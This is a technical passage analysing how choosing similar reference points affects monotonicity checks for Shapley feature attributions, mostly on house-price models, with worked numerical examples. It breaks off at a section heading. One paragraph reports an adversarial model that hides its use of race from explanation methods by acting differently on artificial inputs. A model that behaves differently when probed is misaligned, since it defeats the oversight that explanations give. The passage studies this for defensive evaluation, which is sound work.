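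Three pairs are also far too few, because three numbers have only six possible orders and unrelated attributions would have a one-in-six chance of a perfect score of 1. With four pairs, they would score 0.6 or more in 5 of the 24 possible orders, or 21 per cent of the time. If the attributions are unrelated to the differences and the pairs are independent, the coefficient has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.5 for five pairs and 0.1 for 101 pairs. Pairs that share a home are not independent, so a sample that reuses the same few homes contains less information than the same number of independent pairs.

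Pooling pairs from different explicands can also lower the correlation. Suppose we compare a grade 9 home with three others of the same grade that differ from it by 100, 200 and 300 square feet. In the toy model, the attributions of floor area are $28,000, $56,000 and $84,000. For a grade 1 home compared with three others of its grade, differences of 250, 350 and 450 square feet give $30,000, $42,000 and $54,000. The correlation is 1 for each home, but only 0.37 for the six pairs together.

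Pooling can also hide a failure. Suppose one home is smaller than its three references, with differences of −300, −200 and −100 and attributions of −10, −20 and −30. Another is larger than its references, with differences of 100, 200 and 300 and attributions of 30, 20 and 10. For each home the order is reversed and the correlation is −1, but the pooled correlation is 0.54 because every attribution has the same sign as its difference.

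Calculating a correlation for each explicand and then averaging avoids mixing explicands. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) does this for a related measure, averaging first within each dataset and then across datasets. However, some explicands have no score, because the coefficient is undefined when all the values in one list are equal. This would happen if a home had the same floor area as all its references. In one of that paper's comparisons, requiring a defined correlation reduced the number of usable cases from 493 to 422.

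### Other measures with the same name

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that researchers who evaluate explanations often use one term for different quantities. "Monotonicity" is one such term. In cooperative game theory, it can refer only to the signs of the players' shares. Under the definition in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), a player who never lowers the value of any group must not get a negative share, and a player who never raises it must not get a positive one.

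*Strong monotonicity*, which the economist H. Peyton Young introduced in 1985, compares two games. In machine learning, it compares two models. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adopted it in 2017 for SHAP, their framework for Shapley attributions, and called it *consistency*. As Sarpong and Commey state it, if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution must be at least as large in the second model. Suppose we keep the original pair of homes but change the toy model so that each grade adds 25 dollars per square foot instead of 20. The extra 500 square feet now add 125,000 dollars at grade 6 instead of 110,000, and 150,000 at grade 8 instead of 130,000. The attribution of floor area rises from 120,000 to 137,500 dollars, as consistency requires.

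For pairwise Shapley values, demand monotonicity follows from consistency if the model's output never falls as floor area rises. Raising the explicand's floor area also creates a new game, and under that condition none of floor area's contributions can be lower in the new game. This argument fails for conditional Shapley values, because raising a feature can lower its contribution, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's three-instance example. Conditional Shapley values satisfy consistency but violate demand monotonicity, so describing SHAP as "consistent" doesn't guarantee that an attribution rises with its feature.

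A more confusing measure of the same name also uses Spearman's coefficient. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define monotonicity across the features of a single explanation. For each feature, they keep the others fixed, replace the feature with values drawn from its distribution, and use a loss function to calculate the average change in the prediction. They then correlate these expected losses with the absolute sizes of the attributions. A high score means that the features with the largest attributions are those whose values most affect the prediction. Reversing the sign of every attribution would not change this score, but it would reduce a sign-match rate of 100 per cent to zero if there were no matched features.

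*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) applied this measure to models of house prices. For a neural network, SHAP scored 0.82 and LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions around the instance being explained, scored 0.63. Although these rank correlations are called monotonicity, they don't show whether the attribution of floor area rises with floor area.

Other tests add or remove features in order of importance. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) starts from the reference values and restores the explicand's values one by one, beginning with the least important feature that has a positive attribution. The explanation passes if the predicted probability rises as the features are restored. *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (2022) uses a graded score instead of pass or fail. It orders the features by attribution and calculates the share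 that improve the prediction by more than the next feature in the list.

The deletion measure in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* replaces up to ten features with their training averages, in the order the explanation ranks them, and calculates Spearman's coefficient between the number of features replaced and the total drop in the output. The paper warns that a tiny drop can score highly if it grows consistently. Tiny attributions can also score highly on the rank correlation between feature difference and attribution. For example, attributions of one, two and three cents for differences of 100, 200 and 300 square feet would score 1.

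*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that read documents such as forms and receipts, using two of the measures called monotonicity. These were Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's correlation and a pass-or-fail test that adds features from the lowest attribution to the highest. Most explanations failed the pass-or-fail test, which hardly distinguished between the methods and showed no correlation with the other measures of faithfulness. Saifullah and colleagues judged it unreliable because a little noise at any step is enough to make an explanation fail. Negative attributions may also have contributed to the failures. Adding a feature with a negative attribution should lower the output, so a correct explanation that contains one can fail at the first step.

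*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) treats monotonicity as an assumption rather than a score for explanations. The assumption is that the best set of $n$ features for reproducing a model's output always lies inside the best set of $n + 1$. If it holds, a single ranking of the features can give the best set of every size. No ranking can do this if, for example, the best single feature is floor area but the best two are grade and location.

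## How could the similarity of the two instances change the result?

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for comparing a home with a similar one. Mixing the features of similar homes is less likely to produce an off-manifold input, and matching features drop out of the explanation. Both reasons are sound, but neither covers what happens to the signs and order of the attributions. That is easier to see if we rewrite the pairwise Shapley value to separate the feature difference from everything else. The derivations and numerical examples that follow are this report's own unless a source is named.

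### A difference multiplied by an average slope

Each term in the pairwise Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the prediction when only that feature moves from the reference's value to the explicand's, with the other features fixed at some mixture of the two instances. If we divide a term by the feature difference, we get the model's average slope between the two values at that mixture. So whenever the values differ,

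$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{S} w_S\, m_i(S).$$

Here $m_i(S)$ is the slope when the features in $S$ have their explicand values and the rest have their reference values. The $w_S$ are Shapley's weights, which add up to 1. In the toy model, the slope for floor area is 220 dollars per square foot at grade 6 and 260 at grade 8. The average is 240, and multiplying it by the difference of 500 square feet gives the same 120,000 dollars as before. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes the same average for smooth functions, using the slopes along the edges of the box between two points.

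A theorem of Guillermo Owen, restated in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives another way to interpret the weights. A probability $t$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each of the other features then takes its explicand value with probability $t$ and its reference value otherwise. The slope at the resulting mixture, averaged over many repetitions of both steps, gives the sum in the formula.

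The number of other features with explicand values is therefore equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. If two homes differ in $k$ features, with $k$ at least 2, the terms that include the prediction for one of the actual homes have $2/k$ of the weight. The remaining terms compare one artificial home with another. They have 80 per cent of the weight when the homes differ in ten features, and a third when they differ in three.

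If the model's output never falls as the feature rises, a pairwise attribution never has the wrong sign, however similar or different the two instances are. Sun and Sundararajan call this axiom *conditional nonnegativity*, and their version needs the condition to hold only within the box between the two points.

Suppose the model's output falls as floor area increases for some combinations of features. A closer reference inside the original box gives a smaller box, which may leave those combinations out.

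When two homes differ in only one feature, mixing their features creates no new home, so that feature receives the whole difference between the two homes' predictions. Xu and colleagues checked this on artificial pairs by changing only the floor area of 500 test homes, by up to 250 square feet. The pairwise attributions necessarily equalled the changes in predicted price, while the marginal and conditional attributions did not.

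### How an odd mixture reverses a sign

Suppose a model prices homes by size and number of bedrooms and gives these predictions, in thousands of dollars:

| | 2 bedrooms | 5 bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Small home | 300 | 450 |
| Large home | 100 | 600 |

The reference is the small home with two bedrooms, and the explicand is the large home with five. The training data contained no small homes with five bedrooms and no large homes with two, so the model's predictions for those two combinations are for off-manifold inputs. Changing the size first lowers the price by 200, while changing it after the bedrooms raises the price by 150. Size therefore gets the average, −25, and bedrooms get +325, even though the large home costs 300 more and nobody would consider its size a drawback.

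The attribution accurately summarizes the model, which does predict a lower price for a larger home with two bedrooms. But the training data contained no homes of that kind. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true function throughout the data and still have drastically different Shapley values, because the two functions differ elsewhere. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) counts SHAP among the methods that become unreliable in this way.

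Such mixtures can easily arise with real home sales. In the 16,581 King County sales analysed in *GeoShapley* (2023), the number of bedrooms, the living area and the grade have pairwise correlations above 0.6. Two homes that differ greatly in one of these will usually differ in the others too, so mixing their features gives combinations that rarely sell. Xu and colleagues explained a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree predicts a price from the training homes in the same leaf, so the forest can't return a price outside the range of its data, but its trees can place a large two-bedroom home in a leaf with homes that resemble it in only a few respects.

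The explicand could instead be compared with a slightly smaller home that also has five bedrooms and whose predicted price is 540. Only the size differs, so size gets +60, and the calculation uses neither of the doubtful predictions.

Closeness helps even without an exact match. A mixture differs from the explicand only in features where the reference also differs, so its straight-line distance from the explicand is never greater than the reference's. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with data on a ring in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. On a ring of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the mixtures (0, 0), at the centre, and (1, 1), about 41 per cent further from the centre than the ring is. Two points at 40 and 50 degrees produce mixtures within about 9 per cent of the ring.

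Similarity is harder to ensure for homes than for points on a ring, because bedrooms come in whole numbers and two homes can have a high overall similarity score but differ in the one feature that causes the problem. Xu and colleagues selected some references by a general measure, such as Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, and others by criteria specific to the application, which in home valuation would include location, size and condition. In the bedroom example, any selection rule that didn't match the number of bedrooms could give size a negative attribution.

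A feature that is matched between the two instances gets an attribution of zero. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with the explicand (1, 1) to show how much the attributions depend on the reference. Each feature gets one half when the reference is (0, 0), but the first gets zero and the second gets one when the reference is (1, 0). Both results are valid answers to different questions. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this effect deliberately, for example by comparing a rejected loan applicant with a reference of the same age, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit. For the home above, matching the number of bedrooms corrects the attribution of size but gives bedrooms an attribution of zero.

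### How a closer match can disturb the order

Suppose a home's price is its size multiplied by a local rate in dollars per square foot. Sun and Sundararajan work out the attributions for a product of two variables, and for size the result is

$$\phi_{\text{size}} = (a - a')\,\frac{q + q'}{2},$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the two sizes and $q$ and $q'$ the two local rates. Integrated gradients gives the same answer. If the rates are positive, the sign is right for every pair. The order depends on how much the average rate varies from pair to pair.

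Let the rates vary across homes with variance $s^2$. If we pick each reference at random, the two rates are independent and their average has variance $s^2/2$. If we pick references from the same neighbourhood, so that the two rates are equal, their average has variance $s^2$. In general, if the two rates have correlation $c$, the variance is $s^2(1+c)/2$. So matching on location doubles the variance of the slope, because a random reference dilutes what is peculiar to the explicand's neighbourhood.

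For example, one home is in a district with a rate of 300 dollars per square foot and is 400 square feet larger than its reference. Another is in a district with a rate of 100 dollars per square foot and is 1,000 square feet larger than its reference. If each reference is from the same district as its home, the attributions of size are 120,000 and 100,000 dollars, which is the wrong order because the second home has the larger difference in size. If each reference is from the other district instead, both average rates are 200 dollars and the attributions are 80,000 and 200,000 dollars, which is the right order.

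For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation we can calculate the size of the effect exactly. If the size differences average zero and are independent of the rates, the correlation between difference and attribution is

$$\frac{\bar q}{\sqrt{\bar q^{2} + v}},$$

where $\bar q$ is the mean rate and $v$ is the variance of the pair's average rate. With a mean rate of 200 dollars and a standard deviation of 100, the results are:

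| Size differences | References with random rates | References with matched rates |
|---|---|---|
| Average zero | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| All positive, with mean 400 and standard deviation 100 square feet | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The second row needs a longer formula because the differences no longer average zero. Spearman's coefficient has no equally simple formula, and it may behave differently for some distributions of rates. But extra scatter in the slopes tends to disturb the ranks too, so we should expect matching to lower Spearman's coefficient here.

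A spread of this size is realistic for King County. *GeoShapley* explains a model of the logarithm of the price and finds that location alone lowers a home's price by up to 43 per cent or raises it by up to 123 per cent. Interactions between location and the home's other features are weaker than the main effects. The attributions of Xu and colleagues are in dollars, and effects that add up on a logarithmic scale multiply in dollars. If we ignore the interactions, the same extra floor area would therefore be worth nearly four times as much in the most expensive location as in the cheapest.

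Matching on location lowers the pooled correlation, but it raises the correlation calculated separately for each explicand. An explicand's own local rate is fixed, but with random references the average rate still varies from reference to reference, with variance $s^2/4$. With matched references it doesn't vary at all, so the attributions are exactly proportional to the size differences and the correlation is 1. If every other feature matches too, the order is right, apart from ties, for any model whose prediction never falls as size increases, because each attribution is then the difference between two predictions on the same curve.

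The same thing happens when references approach their explicands in every feature. For a smooth model, all the slopes in the average then approach the slope at the explicand itself, so Shapley values and integrated gradients converge. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that attributions shrink to zero as the neighbourhood does, but shrinking them all in proportion doesn't change their ranks. The slope still varies from one explicand to the next, whichever references are chosen, so a pooled rank correlation need not approach 1 however similar the homes become.

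### Flat stretches and small dips

Decision trees raise another difficulty, because they have no slope in the usual sense. A tree tests conditions such as whether the floor area exceeds 1,850 square feet, and its prediction stays constant until the result of a test changes. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that marginal Shapley values for such models are also constant within each cell of a grid formed by all the thresholds. Similarly, if no tree in the forest has a floor-area threshold between the two homes' sizes, every term in the average for the pairwise value is zero, and so is the attribution.

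Suppose the only thresholds in the relevant range are 1,850 and 2,150 square feet. When a home of 2,100 square feet is compared with one of 1,900, its size receives an attribution of zero because no threshold lies between them. When a home of 1,860 square feet is compared with one of 1,840, its size receives the full value of the step at 1,850. A difference of 20 square feet therefore receives a larger attribution than a difference of 200, even though the model's prediction never falls as size increases.

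Under the sign-match rule of Xu and colleagues, a zero attribution counts as a miss when the two homes differ in floor area. Their forest has 100 trees, each with its own thresholds, so exact zeros are less common than in a single tree. But each leaf must contain at least 15 training homes, which limits how finely a tree can divide the range of floor areas. Zeros should therefore be most frequent for pairs close in floor area, and counting them as misses would worsen the score as the homes became more similar in size.

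*GS-BART* (2025) provides some evidence of uneven slopes in King County models. It plots predicted price against living area at six locations, using another tree-based method. The price rises with area at all six. It jumps at about 5,000 square feet and then levels off. Two homes on either side of the jump that differ by 200 square feet could therefore get a larger attribution than two homes above it that differ by 1,000 square feet.

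A small dip in a model's predictions can even reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose three homes are identical except for size, and an imperfect model prices them at 420,000 dollars for 1,500 square feet, 500,000 for 1,900 and 490,000 for 2,000. The largest home's size gets an attribution of +70,000 dollars when it is compared with the smallest home, but −10,000 when it is compared with the middle one. The comparison with the smallest home also includes the 80,000-dollar rise between 1,500 and 1,900 square feet, which outweighs the dip. All three could be real homes, so the example involves no off-manifold inputs.

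### A reference that moves with the explicand

Demand monotonicity assumes a fixed reference. If a program picks the most similar reference for each explicand, raising the feature can also change the reference. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x$ and the available references are at 8 and 11. For an explicand at 9, the nearer reference is 8 and the attribution is +1. For an explicand at 10, the nearer reference is 11 and the attribution is −1. The feature and the prediction both rise by 1, but the attribution falls by 2.

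An owner who extends a house and asks for a new explanation could find that its floor area now counts against it, when before it counted in its favour. The only reason would be that the program had switched to a larger home for comparison.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes that, for a classifier, the reference should be the point on the decision boundary closest to the explicand, where the classifier is undecided between classes. That point generally changes with the explicand, so the proof of demand monotonicity no longer applies.

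Replacing the single nearest reference with a weighted group doesn't necessarily help. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues weight each reference by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the explicand and the *bandwidth* $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights decline with distance. With references at 8 and 11 and a bandwidth of 1, the attribution falls from +0.86 when the explicand is at 9 to −0.86 when it is at 10. This drop disappears only when the bandwidth exceeds about 2.1, which gives the more distant reference at least a third of the weight.

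This does not affect the difference form. In the example with a single nearest reference, a difference of +1 has an attribution of +1 and a difference of −1 has an attribution of −1, so the sign-match rate is 100 per cent and the rank correlation is 1. A comparison of two versions of the same home must keep the old reference. With the reference kept at 8, the attribution rises from +1 to +2.

### Predictions for each measure

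Two homes can be alike in floor area, or alike in everything else, and for the attribution of floor area these have different effects:

| Measure | The other features become more alike | The feature itself becomes more alike |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-match rate | Rises if odd mixtures were causing wrong signs | Falls if the model has flat stretches or small dips |
| Rank correlation over pooled pairs | Rises if odd mixtures were disturbing the order, and falls if slopes differ between neighbourhoods | Falls if flat stretches, dips or a narrow range of differences obscure the trend |
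| Rank correlation for each explicand | Rises, and reaches 1 (apart from ties) when all other features match and the model never falls | Falls for the same reasons as the pooled correlation |
| Level form with a fixed reference | Always holds if the model never falls as the feature rises | Always holds if the model never falls as the feature rises |

If the program chooses a new reference for each explicand, the level form can fail in either column.

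An overall similarity score combines the two columns, so we can't predict from theory whether a pooled rank correlation will rise or fall with it. Matched features can raise the coefficient by themselves, but if they are excluded, a rise would suggest that removing odd mixtures had more effect than the scatter in slopes. A cleaner test would group the pairs by their difference in floor area, say 400 to 600 square feet, and then compare similar with dissimilar pairs inside each group. The sign-match rate would be more informative there, because the narrow range of differences would weaken any rank correlation. If the rate rose with similarity in the other features, the model's predictions must fall with floor area at some of the mixtures, and checking the crossed predictions would show which ones.

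## What have other studies of close reference points found?

Xu and colleagues scored monotonicity at different levels of similarity and found that it generally rose as the two homes became more alike. Other studies also varied how close the references were to the explicand, but they measured other things, such as how realistic the mixed inputs were or how much an explanation varied between runs, so their evidence on monotonicity is indirect. Some of them report the signs of individual attributions, and a few of these became the opposite of what was expected as the references got closer.

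### Weighting references by distance

Neighbourhood SHAP, the distance-weighted method that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a marginal Shapley value with a weighted average in place of the plain one:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{\bar S})}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S},\, x^{(k)}_{\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th reference, and $D$ and $\sigma$ are the distance and the bandwidth, as before. With a bandwidth of 1, a reference at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, one at distance 1 has 0.37, and one at distance 2 has 0.02.

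If the bandwidth is very wide, all the weights are nearly equal and the result is the ordinary marginal Shapley value. The attributions add up to the explicand's prediction minus the weighted average prediction for its neighbours. For a smooth model, that average approaches the explicand's own prediction as the bandwidth narrows, so the sum shrinks to zero. Each attribution also shrinks to zero, because $v(S)$ approaches the same prediction for every subset $S$. With a finite dataset, the attributions stop shrinking before they reach zero because the weights concentrate on the nearest reference. To compare bandwidths, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore divide the attributions by their standard deviation across features.

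The distance covers only the absent features, so a reference's weight depends on which features are absent. This can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model prices homes by size alone, at 200 dollars per square foot. One reference is 100 square feet larger than the explicand and equally old. The other is 100 square feet smaller and much older. When both features are absent, the older home has almost no weight, so the average prediction is about 20,000 dollars above the explicand's. When only size is absent, the distance ignores age, so the references have equal weight and the average equals the explicand's prediction. Age and size therefore each get an attribution of about −10,000 dollars. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues expect the method to keep the properties of marginal values when the bandwidth is small enough, but a smaller bandwidth doesn't help with only these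 two references.

Their opening example also shows what close references do to the level form of the check, although they use it to make a different point. The model returns $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. If $x_2$ is 2, the output is −4 for $x_1$ up to zero and 8 above it, so it never falls as $x_1$ rises. To simplify the calculation, let $x_2$ be 2 in every reference too, and let $x_1$ follow a standard normal distribution. The attributions of $x_1$ are then:

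| $x_1$ | Output | Marginal Shapley | Neighbourhood SHAP, bandwidth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | −6 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | −4 | −6 | −5.4 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.1 |

The signs are right in every row, and the marginal attribution never falls. The neighbourhood attribution falls from 5.4 to 0.1 as $x_1$ rises from 0.1 to 2, which violates demand monotonicity. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues consider this pattern an advantage, because $x_1$ matters most near zero, where a small change would flip the output. Their argument is reasonable, but a reader who expects the attribution to rise with the feature will see the pattern as a failure.

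### More realistic inputs and better local predictions

The main evidence for close references comes from two other results in the same study. In the first, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained two tree-based classifiers to tell real records from the mixtures that the explanation method creates. The classifiers did significantly worse at small bandwidths, which means that the mixtures had become more realistic if the classifiers were good at recognising real data.

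The study also included a deliberately deceptive model like those built by Slack and others. The model predicted reoffending from race alone when a record looked real, and used an irrelevant column when the record looked artificial. For ten randomly chosen people, the irrelevant column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP with a bandwidth of 0.5, and race received a larger share of the attribution than under KernelSHAP.

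The second result is about local accuracy. A set of attributions can serve as a simple additive model that starts from the average prediction and adds the attribution of each feature that keeps its explicand value. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used such models to predict the output of XGBoost, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees, on perturbed inputs from four datasets. Near the explicand, narrow bandwidths gave significantly smaller errors than wide ones, as expected, since the narrow versions were fitted to that neighbourhood. The advantage was smaller in datasets with more features because, they said, distance is hard to measure meaningfully in many dimensions. Home records with many features would have the same problem.

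More realistic mixtures improve the signs and order of attributions only if unrealistic ones had been spoiling them. Neither result tests this.

### Two attributions that changed sign

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also followed individual attributions as the bandwidth narrowed. Two of them changed sign:

| Case | Attribution with distant references | Attribution with close references | Correlation with the outcome, all data | Correlation with the outcome, similar values only |
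|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature on a warm day, for bike rentals | Positive | Negative | +0.47 | −0.08 |
| Share of lower-status residents, for Boston home values | Negative | Positive | −0.76 | +0.15 |

The warm day had a temperature of 0.82 on a normalised scale, where the median day was at 0.50. The nearby correlation uses only days within 0.05 of that temperature. For the Boston home, 18.76 per cent of local residents were classed as lower-status. The nearby correlation uses homes within one percentage point of that figure.

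A closer reference point can reverse the sign of an attribution here for the same reason as with the small dip in home prices. If a model's predicted rentals rise with temperature but fall slightly on the hottest days, temperature gets a positive attribution when one of those days is compared with a much cooler day, but a negative one when it is compared with a slightly cooler day. The negative attribution describes the model correctly, though anyone who expects rentals to rise with temperature would count it as a failure.

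The attribution with close references may describe the model's behavior near the explicand more accurately, and the expectation, rather than the attribution, may need correcting. In the Boston housing data, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest that among similar homes, with many rooms and a high ratio of pupils to teachers in the area, a larger share of lower-status residents lowers the value less than usual and can even raise it. The comparison with distant references is also valid, but it describes a typical home.

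However, the evidence for these local reversals is weak. The correlations relate features to outcomes in the data, so they describe the model only as far as it has learned the same pattern, and other features also vary within each band. The correlations are also small. For a correlation of −0.08 to lie two standard deviations from zero, the band would need about 600 days, far more than such a narrow range of temperatures is likely to contain. A correlation of +0.15 would need about 180 homes. The sign of an attribution also depends on which side of its neighbours the explicand lies. If the neighbouring days were warmer on average, a rising trend would also produce a negative attribution for temperature. The neighbours are less likely to be warmer here, because most days in the data were cooler than the explicand.

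These cases do not necessarily conflict with the rise in monotonicity that Xu and colleagues found among similar homes, because closer references reveal a turning point only if the model has one. Rentals can plausibly peak at a comfortable temperature, whereas people expect more floor area to add value at any size.

The sign of an attribution can change even when the references stay the same. Using census data on incomes, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained the prediction for a 42-year-old and found a positive marginal attribution for age and a negative one for education. When they averaged the attributions over similar people, both signs reversed.

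### Comparing rejected cases with similar accepted ones

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) uses references that are close to the explicand but receive the opposite prediction. For a rejected loan applicant, these are the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept. The method, Counterfactual SHAP, calculates an ordinary marginal Shapley value against this group. It is meant to explain to applicants why they were rejected when similar people were accepted.

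An applicant also wants to know what to change, but the sign of an attribution doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature. Suppose a model gives high risk scores to people who use almost none or almost all of their credit limit. It rejects one applicant who uses 2 per cent and another who uses 95 per cent, while their accepted neighbours use about 30 per cent. Credit use gets a positive attribution for both applicants because it raised both scores, even though the first should use more credit and the second less.

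Albini and colleagues therefore add a *derived trend* for each feature, which is the sign of the references' average value minus the explicand's value. It is +1 for the first applicant and −1 for the second.

The derived trend is the reversed sign of the feature difference. A sign-match rate could be calculated from this trend and the attribution's sign. For example, if overdue payments have a positive attribution and a trend of −1, the applicant has more of them than the accepted neighbours and they raised the risk score, as expected. Albini and colleagues instead used the two signs to simulate how applicants might act on an explanation.

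Each simulated applicant changed only the few features with the largest positive attributions, moved them in the direction of the trend, and stopped when the model's decision changed. The experiment measured the size of this change in quantiles, so moving one feature from the 50th to the 60th percentile counted as 0.1. It used XGBoost models on two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset, with up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. The score was the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change than a rival method, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

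Albini and colleagues report that their method outperformed the competing methods on all three datasets. Their more detailed results are mixed against the strongest of these, which also compared rejected cases with accepted ones but did not require them to be close.

| Number of neighbours | Home-equity credit, 1 feature changed | Home-equity credit, 5 changed | Lending Club loans, 1 changed | Lending Club loans, 5 changed | Wine, 1 changed | Wine, 5 changed |
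|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 | −31.7 | −28.0 | 8.0 | −0.4 | 8.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 5.3 | −14.0 | 21.6 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 6.4 | −7.8 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 | 3.7 | −1.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 | −37.0 |

When the method used 100 neighbours and applicants could change only one feature, it was outperformed on both credit datasets. It did better when applicants could change several features. Albini and colleagues found that the best number of neighbours was between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset. They suggest that a larger group is less tailored to the applicant, while one or two neighbours give too little information about where the model's decision changes. The closest possible reference was therefore often a poor choice, and methods that rely on a single similar home may have the same problem.

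The comparison also changes both the references and the directions assigned to features. The rival methods had no derived trends, so Albini and colleagues gave them one direction per feature for all applicants, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. Part of any gain or loss may therefore come from the directions. The wine results offer some evidence of this. The training data contained 3,428 wines, so the nearest 1,000 made up at least 29 per cent of those available to the strongest rival. The two sets of references overlapped heavily, yet the scores differed by 37 points. Giving every method the same directions would separate the two effects.

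A follow-up, *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), lists strong monotonicity among the properties that Counterfactual SHAP inherits from Shapley values. This is true only if the references stay fixed, but here each of the two models being compared would have its own references. Demand monotonicity can also fail, because the references change with the applicant.

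*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) described the method as one of the commonly used Shapley methods. In a later and larger comparison, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight kinds of Shapley value on five risk datasets, with 37 people reviewing cases. Their counterfactual version spread credit over many features and was unstable when the input changed slightly. It made reviewers more confident but no more accurate.

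This study differed from the 2022 experiment in that a search program generated the references instead of taking them from nearby data. The attributions also came from a neural network trained to approximate Shapley values. The network agreed with a more thorough calculation on the top feature only 53 per cent of the time, so the approximation may have caused some of the instability.

### Using only real records

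For each subset of features, Cohort Shapley, introduced in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), finds all the real records that are similar to the explicand on those features and averages the model's predictions for them. It never combines feature values from different records. When the subset is empty, the group is the whole dataset. Each added feature narrows the group, until only records similar to the explicand on every feature remain.

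Using only real records removes off-manifold inputs completely, but it doesn't guarantee monotonicity. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that if "similar" means "equal", the method becomes a conditional Shapley value based on the observed data. It would then violate demand monotonicity in Sundararajan and Najmi's three-instance example.

Someone also has to decide what counts as similar for each feature. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) points out that a definition taken from a set of decision trees is hard to interpret, because similarity generally differs from tree to tree.

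### Work from 2025 and 2026

Apart from Xu and colleagues, who scored monotonicity at different levels of similarity, recent researchers have studied closeness and monotonicity separately. *Shapley in Context* proves that pairwise Shapley values satisfy monotonicity axioms but does not test whether closer references improve monotonicity. The studies that vary the references measure properties other than monotonicity.

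In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) replace absent features with the explicand's own values, slightly and randomly changed. Their simulation with three groups of patients illustrates the harm that distant references can do. They changed the rule for one group and explained the prediction for a patient in another. SHAP's attribution to the second feature turned from positive to negative, although nothing had changed near that patient. VARSHAP's attributions were more stable.

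VARSHAP measures how much a feature reduces the variance of the output, so by design it ignores whether the feature raises or lowers the output. In a linear model of house prices, floor area would get the same attribution whether the slope was +150 or −150 dollars per square foot, and whatever the floor area was. The check for monotonicity therefore does not apply to VARSHAP. Gajewski and colleagues do evaluate the method with a score called MonotonicityCorrelation, but they use it to measure faithfulness to the model.

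Stability between runs is a more common concern. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, chose references by a similarity score that gives more weight to important features. Across five datasets and ten models, this reduced the variability of explanations by about 38 per cent on average. Some reduction is expected, because a similarity rule can pick the same references each time, whereas random draws vary.

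Explanations can be stable and still differ from those the full data would give. Hwang and colleagues compared random references with a small set of cluster averages. The averages gave much more stable explanations, but for a decision tree on one credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially from those of the full-data explanation in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent with random references. They argue that a compressed set of references defines a different quantity, so the gap is not simply an error. A set of close neighbours also defines a different quantity.

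Two papers report little effect from choices about references other than how close they are. *RelShap* (2026) calls the effect negligible when the reference data and the training data have the same distribution, a condition that deliberately choosing close references breaks. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) found almost the same feature importances with 50, 100, 150 and 200 references. Those importances average the absolute values of attributions over many explicands, so they would not change if every sign were reversed.

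Single explanations are more sensitive to the choice of references. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) explained one case from each of four time-series datasets with ten sets of references, and KernelSHAP's attributions varied more than those of the five other methods. Variation was measured by cosine similarity between whole explanations, which does not show whether any attribution rose with its feature's value.

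## What does passing or failing the check show?

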